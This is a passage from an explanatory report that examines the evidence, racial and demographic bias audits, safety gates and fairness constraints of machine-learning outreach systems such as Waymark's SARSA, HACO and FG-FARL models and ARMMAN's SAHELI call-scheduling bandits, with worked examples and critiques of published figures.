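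Two registered trials study related uses of AI. According to the registry entry reproduced in Tundra Space's *CITE*, Waymark planned to start a randomised trial with 240 patients in September 2026. It tests software that checks AI-written care plans against published evidence and warns clinicians about hazards, so its results will have little bearing on the SARSA model. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes a much larger study at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, which will use machine learning to decide who gets outreach about social needs and has a target of 249,660 Medicaid members. The researchers plan to compare regions without randomising them. The main outcome is how many of the people screened have such needs, which won't show whether anyone's health improved.

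Waymark appears to have enough patients to test the SARSA model in a randomised trial. Its records for the original study covered 3,175 patients in two states. If the model reduces acute care events by 12 percentage points, from 58% to 46%, a trial with about 270 patients in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. If the reduction is half that, the trial would need about 1,070 patients in each arm. The main complication is that a health worker who sees the recommendations for some patients may start treating the others differently too. Randomising whole care teams would prevent this but require more patients.

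## Are some groups of patients misjudged or passed over more often?

A ranking can help patients on average and still serve one group badly, even if nobody intends it and the software has no data on which group each patient belongs to. This can happen because the algorithm's target reflects that group's needs less accurately, because the records include few patients like them, or because they have had less chance to see a doctor and so have less information in their records. The best-known case involves an ordinary prediction model rather than reinforcement learning, but hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes much like Waymark's.

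### A score that predicted spending

Many US health systems offer extra help from nurses and other staff to patients with complicated illnesses, and use commercial risk scores to find these patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had access, rare for outsiders, to the scores, the data used to produce them and the patients' later health. Their main sample came from a large academic hospital and included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

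The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted costs similarly for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes.

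The two findings fit together because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide time off work, a way to reach the clinic or a doctor the patient trusts. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients.

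Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the effect on selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The rise to 46.5% came from a simulation that used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm has in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly attributes it to a change of target. Choosing a different target, which designers might do in an afternoon, still made a large difference. When the researchers trained new models on different targets, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

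A third model predicted only the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which is close to what Waymark's reward counts. Its share of Black patients fell between those of the other two models. Acute care costs therefore seem to be a better target than total spending, at least for this hospital's patients, but using them does not remove the problem.

### What has changed since 2019?

The researchers worked with the algorithm's developer on a correction. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, adding a prediction of chronic illnesses to the model reduced the measured bias by 84%. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Milliman (2020), which sells a competing set of risk scores, tested two of its Medicare models for racial bias and published a report,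 although a company's test of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent one.

Obermeyer and colleagues also released data for others to study. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the data to show that when a model predicts a stand-in for need, leaving out some information can make its scores both fairer and more accurate. Suppose the stand-in is spending, and two patients are equally ill but one lives far from any clinic. Adding distance to the model improves its forecast of spending, because she will use less care, but it also lowers her score even though she needs just as much help.

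Health organisations still rely heavily on such tools. One health insurer or similar payer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said algorithms were "implemented in almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

### Thin files and small groups

A better target doesn't help much if the records capture it less completely for some groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. Black patients in the US tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. Suppose 20 in every 100 people in each of two groups have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 16 of those 20 in one group and 10 in the other. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly will put the risk at 16% and 10%. Adding each person's group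 to the model's inputs doesn't fix this, because the model then learns the difference in diagnosis more precisely.

A patient's file can also be incomplete because their care is spread over several clinics and no single record system holds all of it. *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity* (2023) examines such gaps as a source of bias in diabetes predictions, using records from across Florida. In a system like Waymark's, a gap can lower a patient's risk score or leave the model unable to match a social need with help.

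Estimates for small groups are imprecise even when every patient's record is complete. Only 33 of the 3,175 patients in Waymark's SARSA study were Asian, and about 23 of them would have been in the training data. If half of those 23 had an acute care event, the margin of error on that rate would be about 20 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for the largest group in the study. A model fills the gap with data from other patients, which works only if the small group responds to help in the same way.

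SAHELI also had far too little data to learn how women who had never been to school respond to calls. They made up 2.8% of those enrolled, so a thousand random calls would include only about 28 of them. The system therefore had to estimate their responses from clusters made up mostly of other women.

### The equalised-odds gap

Researchers usually check for unequal errors by comparing two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom it flagged anyway. A model satisfies *equalised odds* if both rates are the same in every group. Basu and colleagues measure how far a model falls short with the *equalised-odds gap*:

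$$\text{gap} = \max\big(|TPR_A - TPR_B|,\ |FPR_A - FPR_B|\big)$$

With more than two groups, the gap is the largest difference between any two. The invented example below has 200 patients in each group, and the model flags those it predicts will have an acute care event.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Had an event | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 35 |
| **True positive rate** | **80%** | **70%** |
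| Had no event | 100 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged | 20 | 36 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **24%** |

The true positive rates differ by 10 percentage points and the false positive rates by 4. The gap is the larger of the two, 10 points. The model misses three in ten group B patients who will be hospitalised, compared with two in ten in group A.

A weaker standard, *equal opportunity*, compares only the true positive rates. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) warns that neither standard transfers easily to health care, because the harm from each kind of error depends on the setting. A missed patient may end up in an ambulance, which is much worse than an unnecessary phone call.

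### When is a recommendation a true positive?

You can check a prediction by seeing whether the event happens, but a recommendation is harder to judge. Suppose the SARSA model recommends housing help, the care team gives mental health support instead, and the patient stays out of hospital. Nobody knows what housing help would have done, so nobody can say whether the recommendation was right. Even if the team had followed it and she had stayed well, she might have stayed well without it.

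Good care can even make correct predictions look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and all 200 would have gone to hospital without help. Health workers prevent 30 of the visits in one group and 10 in the other. The records show 30 false positives in the first group and 10 in the second, so the model seems to make more mistakes about the group the programme helped more. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists such intervention effects among the known problems with using recorded outcomes to build and judge decision tools.

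Basu and colleagues don't define a "positive" for the SARSA model, which chooses among nine kinds of help. They give the formula above and describe the true positive rate as a measure of benefit and the false positive rate as a measure of harm. Elsewhere in the article, they describe the same results as differences in acute event rates, which would be a different measure. They also report a gap for usual care, although the staff were choosing what to do and weren't predicting anything.

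### A 5.6-point gap and three Asian patients

Whatever the figures measure, they are smaller for the SARSA model than for usual care.

| | Usual care | SARSA model | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | 8.9% | 5.6% | 3.3 (1.1 to 5.5) |
| Sex | 5.3% | 3.8% | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.7) |

Basu and colleagues set 5% as the largest acceptable gap between groups. The model meets that limit for sex but not for race and ethnicity, yet they conclude that the approach maintains fairness across groups. It would be more accurate to say that the gap for race and ethnicity narrowed but stayed above 5%.

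The improvement is also simulated. The article describes the gaps as based on observed outcomes, but no care team followed the model, so the model's results must come from the same simulator that produced the 12-point fall in acute events. If the simulator is wrong about a group of patients, perhaps because it learned from very few of them, the gap will be wrong too.

The test set contained 318 patients. If it had the same mix as the whole study, the groups were about this size:

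| Group | Whole study | Test set (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Other or multiple races | 2,181 | 218 |
| White | 423 | 42 |
| Black | 376 | 38 |
| Hispanic | 162 | 16 |
| Asian | 33 | 3 |

One category contains 68.7% of the patients and could combine people with very little in common. A model could treat some of them much worse than others without affecting the published gap.

The remaining groups are too small for a gap of 5.6 points to be plausible. In a group of three patients, the event rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and none of these is within 5.6 points of the model's overall rate of 46%. Even if Black and White patients had the same underlying risk, the rates in samples of 38 and 42 would differ by about 9 points on average by chance. A gap of only 5.6 points across all five groups is therefore suspiciously small if the rates come from counting events. The researchers may have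 merged groups, or they may have averaged the simulator's predicted probabilities, which vary much less than real outcomes. Averaging would also help explain the narrow intervals, as would the use of the same patients for both policies.

How many patients would a proper check need? For two groups with event rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is

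$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

When both rates are near 50%, each $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25, so detecting a 5-point gap requires 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 patients in each group. A study with 38 Black and 42 White patients could reliably detect only gaps of about 31 points or more.

Measuring the true positive rate takes still more patients, because only those who have an event count towards it. If about half have one, each group needs around 3,100 people, nearly as many as the whole SARSA study. Where 1% of patients are Asian, a programme would need records on about 150,000 people to find 1,570 Asian patients. Few programmes are that large, so most could detect only very large gaps unless they pooled data with others.

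### Fewer hospital visits: less need or less access?

Waymark's larger dataset doesn't have this problem. In the HACO study, Basu and colleagues audited 2.77 million decisions by age, sex and race. They added up the reward in each episode of care and averaged the totals for each group. Adverse events count as negative reward, so an average closer to zero means fewer of them.

| Group | Number in group | Average return |
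|---|---|---|
| Black | 51,925 | −0.150 |
| White | 91,546 | −0.177 |
| Asian | 12,843 | −0.199 |
| Hispanic | 17,046 | −0.206 |
| Other | 93,105 | −0.218 |

The group sizes add up to about 266,000, but the dataset has only 168,126 patients. The sizes probably count episodes, since one patient can have several. Multiplying each group's size by its average return supports this, because the total is about −50,300 and an adverse event followed about 50,500 of the 2.77 million decisions (1.82%). Each event therefore seems to count as −1, which would mean about 15 events per 100 episodes for Black patients and 22 for the "other" group.

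The difference is too large to be due to chance in groups of this size. But the returns come from a period when staff made the decisions, so they show how patients fared under existing care, not how HACO would treat them. They are useful as a baseline, and Basu and colleagues rightly present them as descriptive.

Black patients may have fewer recorded visits because they are healthier than the others or because the programme has served them well. But people who can't easily get to a hospital, or who put off going because of how staff treated them last time, also have fewer recorded visits, so a low count doesn't establish that Black patients need the least extra help. The length of an episode matters too, because a patient followed for three months has less time to have an event than one followed for a year.

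The data from Obermeyer and colleagues showed the opposite pattern. Black patients averaged more emergency visits a year than White patients (0.35 compared with 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 compared with 4.94). Those patients had commercial insurance or Medicare, while Waymark's are all on Medicaid, so the two groups of Black patients may differ in many ways. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that few hospital visits mean good health.

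A programme could investigate by using a measure of health that doesn't depend on patients deciding to seek care. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure, though patients still had to see someone to be tested. Home visits would reach more people. A programme could also compare how sick patients are when they arrive at hospital. If one group comes less often but is much sicker on arrival, poor access is the more likely explanation.

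The audit by sex is harder to use because the researchers counted everyone of unknown sex as male. On that basis, men's average return was −0.195 and women's was −0.184. The researchers call this choice conservative, but it could make the measured difference larger or smaller than the true one. A separate "unknown" row would have been more informative, since patients with missing details may also have the least information in their records.

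### Who got SAHELI's calls?

ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour women with less money and less education, and Verma and colleagues later checked whether it had. Women with no schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those picked for calls, so they were about twice as likely to be picked as the average enrolled woman. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those picked. These comparisons are with everyone enrolled, so they include any effect of the rule that excluded long-term non-listeners.

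This is a good result by ARMMAN's own standard, but nothing in the reward guaranteed it. The poorer and less educated women happened to be in clusters with higher Whittle indexes, and retraining on new data could change that. The result is also consistent with the complaint from ARMMAN's staff, described earlier, that many calls went to low-risk women, because women without schooling received only about one call in 18 even after their share doubled.

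Checking who is selected can also miss serious bias. In the Obermeyer study, Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically, so they too were over-represented, but the algorithm still selected too few of them given how ill they were. To rule out the same problem, ARMMAN would need to compare each group's share of calls with some measure of need, and check whether the predictions were equally accurate for women with and without schooling. Verma and colleagues give the prediction error only for all the women together.

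ARMMAN did not collect the caste or religion of the pregnant women whose phone numbers it holds. This protects them from having those details leaked or misused. It also means that nobody can audit the calls for discrimination on either ground, which the Indian government's principles for responsible AI forbid.

A ranking can still be biased if it leaves out caste and religion. Verma and colleagues predicted listening from registration details such as income and language, which may be related to caste or religion. The algorithm in the Obermeyer study was biased even though it left out race.

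A charity could avoid this problem by running a voluntary, anonymous survey and keeping the answers out of the ranking system. If about a fifth of women get a call, surveying around 1,000 women from each group would be enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between the groups' chances of getting one. The survey would have to include women who didn't get a call as well as those who did, and some would reasonably refuse to answer.

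### Equal selection, equal error or equal benefit?

People who agree that a ranking should be fair may disagree about what fairness means. They may want each group to get its share of the calls, the predictions to be equally accurate for every group, or every group to benefit equally. Even a perfect algorithm can't always meet all three goals.

Two hypothetical neighbourhoods, A and B, have 100 women each and share 40 calls. A call would raise the chance of listening by 0.30 for 30 women in A but only 10 in B, perhaps because more women in B share a phone. It would raise the chance by 0.05 for everyone else. A "positive" here is a woman whose chance would rise by 0.30, and the system identifies these women without error.

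| Rule | Calls (A, B) | Extra listeners (A, B) | Total | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 30, 10 | 9.0, 3.0 | 12.0 | 0 points |
| Equal selection | 20, 20 | 6.0, 3.5 | 9.5 | 33 points |
| Equal benefit | 13, 27 | 3.9, 3.9 | 7.8 | 57 points |

Ranking purely by benefit makes no errors in either neighbourhood, but A gets three times as many calls as B. If the calls are divided equally, A loses three listeners and B gains half a listener. Equalising the benefit reduces the total by a third, although if equal benefit means the same gain *per call*, the top row already achieves it. The example also shows that a small equalised-odds gap isn't enough to determine whether an allocation is fair, since someone still has to decide whether B's smaller share is acceptable.

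Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue that equalising selection or error rates can harm every group. Their main example is lung cancer screening, where the recommended threshold is a 2% risk, below which the scan is expected to do more harm than good. At that threshold, 62% of White people in their data would qualify, compared with 74% of Black people and about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people. Giving every group a rate of 62% would leave people in the Asian, Hispanic and Black groups worse off, because it would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2% and turning away Black people with a risk of up to 2.6%.

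The argument is convincing for screening, but it applies less directly to a limited number of phone calls. An extra call to a woman in B is unlikely to harm her, but the woman in A who would have got it goes without, so the choice is between two people who could both gain. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity when resources are scarce, and ask them to make the trade-off openly instead of hiding it in a distorted risk score. Programmes can build such a choice into the software by giving each group its own threshold, as Basu and colleagues do in FG-FARL, which the next section covers.

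Of the studies of these two programmes, the Providence study comes closest to measuring whether groups benefit equally. In it, Sheth and colleagues estimated how much the switch to benefit ranking reduced acute care visits in each group.

| Patients | Fewer visits per 1,000 member-months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 106.1 | 74 to 138 |
| Hispanic | 82.4 | 47 to 118 |
| Black | 64.7 | 15 to 114 |

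The paper describes the reductions in visits as similar, but its estimate for Black patients is about 40% smaller than its estimate for White patients, and the study is too small to show whether the difference is real. The published intervals imply that the reduction for Black patients could be as large as the one for White patients, or smaller by up to 100 visits per 1,000 member-months. The overall effect also seems too large to take at face value, for reasons given in an earlier section, and whatever inflated it may have affected some groups' results more than others.

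## Can safety and fairness limits be built into the ranking?

Designers can write safety and fairness limits into the software without waiting for an audit to reveal harm or unfairness. The software can withhold risky recommendations, for example, or reserve some calls for people it would otherwise pass over. Waymark's researchers have described several such limits for their models, and computer scientists have developed fairer versions of the restless bandit.

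### HACO's safety gate

HACO, one of the methods Waymark's researchers published in September 2025, includes a safety gate, a threshold on predicted harm above which the system sets a case aside. Basu and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. They fit a simple statistical model that predicts the chance of an adverse event, such as an unplanned emergency visit, soon after each decision. Its main inputs are how far the patient is into the record and the previous reward, which shows whether the last step ended in an adverse event.
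2. They apply the model to records it hasn't seen and set the threshold τ (tau) at the value that 90% of the predicted risks fall below. This came to 0.038, or a 3.8% chance of an adverse event.
3. They drop every record at or above the threshold and learn the policy from the rest.

The second step is a form of *conformal calibration*. If α (alpha) is the share of cases to set aside, here 0.10, then

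$$\tau = \text{the } (1-\alpha) \text{ quantile of } \hat p(s_1), \dots, \hat p(s_M),$$

where the $\hat p$ are the predicted risks for the M held-out records. As long as new cases resemble the held-out ones, about 90% of them will pass. This holds however poor the risk model is, which is the attraction of conformal methods.

But the guarantee covers only the share of cases that pass, not how much harm follows. If random numbers replaced the predicted risks, 90% of cases would still pass, and harm would be as common among them as among all cases. Any safety therefore has to come from the risk model. HACO's model is fairly good. Given one record that was followed by an adverse event and one that wasn't, it assigns the higher risk to the first 81% of the time.

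In Basu and colleagues' formula, lowering α loosens the gate, although they write that a smaller α makes it stricter. With α at 0.05, the threshold moves up to the 95th percentile and the gate sets aside 5% of cases instead of 10%. They present α as a "safety dial" that a programme can set cautiously at first, but a manager who lowered it to be careful would set aside fewer cases.

### Who gets set aside?

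The first two rows below are published figures, and the third follows from them.

| Records | Share of all records | Followed by an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.82% |
| Kept | 87.9% | 1.15% |
| Set aside | 12.1% | about 6.7% |

Basu and colleagues report the fall from 1.82% to 1.15% as a 37% relative reduction in harm, but no patient's care changed. Both rates come from the same old records, in which staff made all the decisions. The second rate is lower because the gate removed the riskiest eighth of the records from the count, and those records contain about 44% of all the adverse events.

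The gate can only pick out patients in danger, because the harm model doesn't take the action into account. Suppose a patient, Denise, was in the emergency department last week, and the model puts her risk at 7%. That figure is the same whether a health worker visits her, texts her or does nothing, so either all nine actions pass or none does. The gate therefore can't separate risky actions from safe ones, although Basu and colleagues describe it as suppressing risky choices.

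The gate's effect on Denise depends on how a programme uses it. If it operates only during training, the policy will still make a recommendation for her, learned from records that exclude people in her situation. Basu and colleagues suggest in their paper on FG-FARL, the successor to HACO, that the system could also withhold recommendations above the threshold. That is sensible if a nurse takes over the case, but if the case drops off the list, the gate denies help to patients whose risk is nearly six times that of the patients who stay on it.

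### Blocking actions instead of patients

To block dangerous actions, the model would have to predict the risk under each action. This requires records of each action in similar situations and of why staff chose it. Without those reasons, the gate can block a helpful action. In the invented housing example from an earlier section, help lowered everyone's risk, but the records showed acute care events for 44% of the patients who got it and 36% of those who didn't. A gate that blocks any action with a predicted risk above 40% would block housing help and allow staff to withhold it.

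A fixed threshold is also the wrong rule for somebody who is already in danger. If Denise's risk is 7% with a home visit and 9% without one, both are above 3.8%, yet the visit is clearly safer. It would make more sense to compare each action with doing nothing, and block it when

$$\hat p(\text{harm} \mid s, a) - \hat p(\text{harm} \mid s, \text{nothing}) > \delta,$$

where δ (delta) is the largest increase in risk the programme will accept.

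The SARSA model uses *action masking*, which relies on rules instead of predicted risks. The mask first removes any action that breaks a clinical constraint or doesn't suit the patient's current state. The model then recommends the action with the highest estimated value from those left.

A mask can block some actions and allow others, even when there are no past records of them. But it covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and the article by Basu and colleagues doesn't list the rules. The rules evidently didn't exclude actions that staff had hardly ever tried, because the model recommended one of these, substance use support, in 26% of decisions. Such a rule would be easy to add. For example, the mask could remove any action with fewer than 50 past examples among similar patients.

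In the third of the September 2025 papers, Basu and colleagues write that texts, calls and visits carry little clinical risk. In most of these programmes, a patient is more likely to be harmed by getting the wrong kind of help, or getting it too late, than by the contact itself.

### A separate threshold for each group

A single threshold may set aside more of one group's records than another's. FG-FARL therefore gives each group $g$ its own threshold, $\tau_g$, set in one of two ways.

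In *equal-coverage* mode, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the group's own predicted risks, so about the same share of every group passes. In *capped-harm* mode, the method first calculates $\bar h$, the harm rate among the records that pass a single threshold for everyone. Each group then gets the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\text{harm rate among the group's kept records} \le \bar h + \varepsilon,$$

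with ε (epsilon) set at 2 percentage points. Basu and colleagues tried both modes on groups defined by race.

| Mode | Records kept, lowest and highest group | Adverse events among kept records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 87.5% to 88.1% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Capped harm | 99.6% to 99.7% | 1.6% to 1.8% |

The harm cap has almost no effect. If $\bar h$ is about 1.15%, as in the HACO study, the cap is 3.15%, while the harm rate with no gate is only 1.82%. Basu and colleagues tested three values of α and report that the caps held each time. They were bound to hold because the cap is always at least 2%, which is above the harm rate with no gate. The cap would affect a typical group only if ε were below about 0.7 percentage points.

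Groups with fewer than 200 held-out records use the single threshold, because an estimate from so few records would be unstable. That is a good reason, but 200 is still a low minimum. At a harm rate of 1.8%, 200 records contain about four adverse events, far too few for setting a harm cap. The records might also come from only a dozen people, since the average patient has about 16. In equal-coverage mode, the paper's theorem guarantees a group of 200 coverage of only about 80%, at 95% confidence. The smallest groups also don't get their own threshold, even if the single one suits them badly.

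### What equal coverage promises a patient

Basu and colleagues describe coverage as access to outreach, but 88% coverage means that 88% of a group's records pass the gate and go into training. A patient in that group might reasonably think it means that 88% of people like her get a call, but coverage doesn't determine who gets a call or what kind of help they get. Its effect on recommendations must be tiny, because the learned policy gives practically the same mix of actions to everyone.

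Equal coverage can also treat patients with the same risk differently. Suppose the 90th percentile of predicted risk is 3% in one group and 5% in another. A patient with a 4% risk is set aside in the first group but kept in the second. If a nurse reviews everyone who is set aside, the patient in the second group misses a review that someone with the same predicted risk in the first group gets. A programme therefore has to decide whether passing the gate is a benefit or a burden before it can say which group a threshold favours.

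### Putting a price on staff time

The third paper adds limits at the moment of recommendation, so that managers can adjust them without retraining the model. Each action gets the score

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \beta\,\text{sd}(s,a) - \lambda\,\hat p(s,a) - \lambda_c\,c(a).$$

$\bar Q$ is the average estimated value from several models trained on different samples of the records, and sd measures how much their estimates differ. The last two terms penalise predicted harm and staff effort. The effort cost $c(a)$ is the time an action takes multiplied by the wage, plus travel. The penalty weights β, λ and $\lambda_c$ are the settings a manager can change.

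This time the harm model includes the action. The method also has a local gate, which finds the patients most similar to Denise, typically 200, and blocks an action if her predicted risk under that action is high compared with theirs.

However, the local gate still doesn't distinguish between actions. In the basic model that Basu and colleagues describe, switching from a text to a visit changes everybody's log-odds of harm by the same amount, so Denise's place among her neighbours stays the same. If she is over the threshold for one action, she is over it for all nine. The harm penalty in the score does distinguish between actions, and the gate could too if the model allowed an action to affect different patients differently. Decision trees, which Basu and colleagues mention as an alternative, can do this.

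The cost penalty has a much larger effect. A hypothetical choice between a home visit and a text, ignoring the uncertainty and harm terms, illustrates this.

| | Estimated value | Effort | Score with no cost penalty | Score with a penalty of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit | −0.10 | 16 | −0.10 | −4.10 |
| Text | −0.15 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.40 |

The visit prevents five more adverse events per hundred patients than the text, so it scores higher if each event counts as −1 and effort carries no penalty. But a penalty of 0.25 per unit of effort makes each unit count as much as a quarter of an adverse event. The visit takes 15 more units than the text, so its extra effort counts as nearly four events, which is more than any single visit could prevent.

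The published results show the same jump.

| Cost penalty | Average effort | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | −0.131 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | −0.147 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | −0.151 |
| 1 | 1.01 | −0.153 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.153 |

The smallest penalty in the table is estimated to cut effort by 93% but also to allow about 16 more adverse events per 1,000 episodes of care. A programme that wanted a smaller cut in effort and fewer added adverse events would have to try far smaller penalties. In the invented example, the two actions tie at a penalty of about 0.003.

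Elsewhere in the paper, Basu and colleagues report very different figures for a penalty of zero, with an average effort of 0.05 and a value of almost exactly zero. A value of zero would mean the method prevents practically every adverse event, and an effort of 0.05 is a twentieth of what the least demanding action requires. The evaluation may have counted patients whose every action was blocked as needing no effort and coming to no harm. The claim that the method cuts effort by two orders of magnitude without losing value depends on these figures, so it isn't safe to rely on.

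Nobody has checked how the cost penalty affects different demographic groups, because the study's dataset lost nearly all its demographic details when Waymark removed identifying information. The penalty most affects people whom staff can reach only in person. If a programme entered each patient's actual travel time, people in remote places would also get fewer visits than equally ill people nearby. Basu and colleagues plan pilots with matched controls.

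### A guaranteed chance of a call

The usual worry with restless bandits is that some people never get a call. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 patients who shared 10 calls at each of 1,000 steps. Under an ordinary Whittle index policy, almost half the patients never got a call, while about 30% got more than 50 each. Neglect can also reinforce itself, because a patient who goes without calls may enter a state in which one call does little good, and this keeps her index low.

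Their remedy is to guarantee each patient at least η (eta) calls in any period of L steps:

$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{period}} a_{i,t} \ge \eta$$

The system follows the usual ranking until a patient's guarantee is about to lapse, then gives that patient the last place on the call list. In the simulation, each patient was guaranteed two calls every 50 steps, which took up 200 of the 500 available calls. Li and Varakantham also allow a guarantee for a whole region, but a programme could meet it by repeatedly calling the same few people there.

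ARMMAN had far too few calls to guarantee every woman one, but it could have guaranteed each woman some chance of getting a call. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) describes ProbFair, a policy that stays within the budget and keeps each person's probability of a call at every step between a minimum and a maximum.

Suppose a programme has 20,000 women and 1,000 calls a week, and guarantees each woman a 2% chance of a call every week. The guarantee takes up 400 of the calls. A woman at the bottom of the ranking has a 33% chance of at least one call in 20 weeks.

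In ARMMAN's 2021 trial, calls in rotation saved only about a sixth as much listening as calls by index. If the 400 guaranteed calls did no better than calls in rotation, the programme would lose roughly a third of its total benefit. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the other 600 calls would go to the women with the highest indexes, and some of the guaranteed calls would reach women whose indexes were high enough for a call anyway.

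### Calls in proportion to benefit

A programme could also let everyone's chance of a call depend on how much calls would help her. Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, define a patient's *merit* as the share of time she would spend in the good state if she always got a call, minus the share if she never did. For a woman in the two-state model of listening, each share is

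$$f = \frac{p_{01}}{1 - p_{11} + p_{01}},$$

where $p_{01}$ is the chance that she starts listening and $p_{11}$ the chance that she carries on.

With the probabilities from the first section, Meena would listen 50% of the time without calls and 77% of the time with constant calls, so her merit is 0.27. Rekha's chance of starting to listen was 0.05 without a call and 0.08 with one. Suppose her chance of continuing to listen is 0.80 without a call and 0.82 with one. Her merit is then 0.11.

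In their experiments, Sood and colleagues made the chance of a call proportional to $e^{3\mu}$, where μ (mu) is the merit. If Meena and Rekha were competing for one call, Meena would get it 62% of the time. Replacing the 3 with 10 would raise her share to 83%, and replacing it with 0 would give both women an equal chance. The programme has to choose this number, and that choice settles most of the moral question.

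Unlike SAHELI, this algorithm learns the probabilities by trying calls on people as it goes. Sood and colleagues prove that its choices approach the intended shares, but only when one call is made at a time. Their experiments used artificial data and a model of patients using breathing machines for sleep apnoea, and each ran for two million steps. A programme that makes weekly calls gets about 40 steps in a pregnancy.

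### Three ways to divide two calls

Guaranteeing everyone a chance of a call doesn't make their results more equal. In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out that such a guarantee may send help to people who would have done well without it. Their methods are based on each group's outcomes. An outer calculation divides the calls between groups, and the Whittle index then picks people within each group.

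If $V_g(b_g)$ is the total reward that group $g$ can expect from $b_g$ calls, $n_g$ is its size and $B$ is the number of calls available, the usual objective is to maximise the sum of the $V_g$. Killian and colleagues replace the sum with one of two alternatives:

$$\text{Maximin reward:}\quad \max_{b}\ \min_g \frac{V_g(b_g)}{n_g}$$

$$\text{Nash welfare:}\quad \max_{b}\ \prod_g V_g(b_g)$$

In both cases the $b_g$ must add up to $B$. Maximin raises the average of the worst-off group. Nash welfare multiplies the groups' totals together, so a given gain counts for more in a group with a low total.

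Their example has two groups of the same size and two calls. The first group's reward is $2b+1$ and the second's is $4(b+1)$.

| Calls (first, second group) | Rewards | Sum | Lowest | Product | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 1, 12 | **13** | 1 | 12 | Largest total |
| 1, 1 | 3, 8 | 11 | 3 | **24** | Nash welfare |
| 2, 0 | 5, 4 | 9 | **4** | 20 | Maximin |

Compared with the largest total, Nash welfare gives up 2 of the 13 units of reward and maximin gives up 4.

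The software reaches these answers by assigning calls one at a time. Under maximin, the first call goes to the first group because its reward is lower, at 1 unit against the second group's 4. That call raises it to 3, which is still lower, so the first group gets the second call too. Under Nash welfare, each call goes to the group whose reward would grow by the largest proportion. The first call would triple the first group's reward but only double the second group's, so the first group gets it. The second call would raise the first group's reward by only two thirds but would still double the second group's, so the second group gets it.

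Maximin can use the whole budget on the worst-off group even when calls barely help that group. This might happen with a group of women like Rekha. In an artificial test with 33 calls for 100 patients, maximin allocated many of the calls to two groups that hardly benefited from them, while Nash welfare did not.

Nash welfare is biased towards small groups because it favours larger percentage gains. Suppose every woman would listen for 10 weeks without a call, and a call adds 2 weeks. One call raises the total by 2% in a group of 10 women but by 0.2% in a group of 100, so the small group keeps getting priority. Dividing each total by group size doesn't help, because the percentage gains stay the same. To correct the bias, Killian and colleagues copy random members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. They then allocate the calls and scale each group's share back down.

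In a simulated maternal health programme, the equitable policies reduced total reward by at most 15% and made the groups' results two to four times more equal, as measured by the Gini index. In two of three diabetes simulations, they reduced total reward by almost nothing. But the maternal health simulation allowed calls to 30% of the women at each step (60 of 200), while staff in ARMMAN's 2021 trial could call about 3% of a group each week. The loss of reward could be larger or smaller when calls are that scarce.

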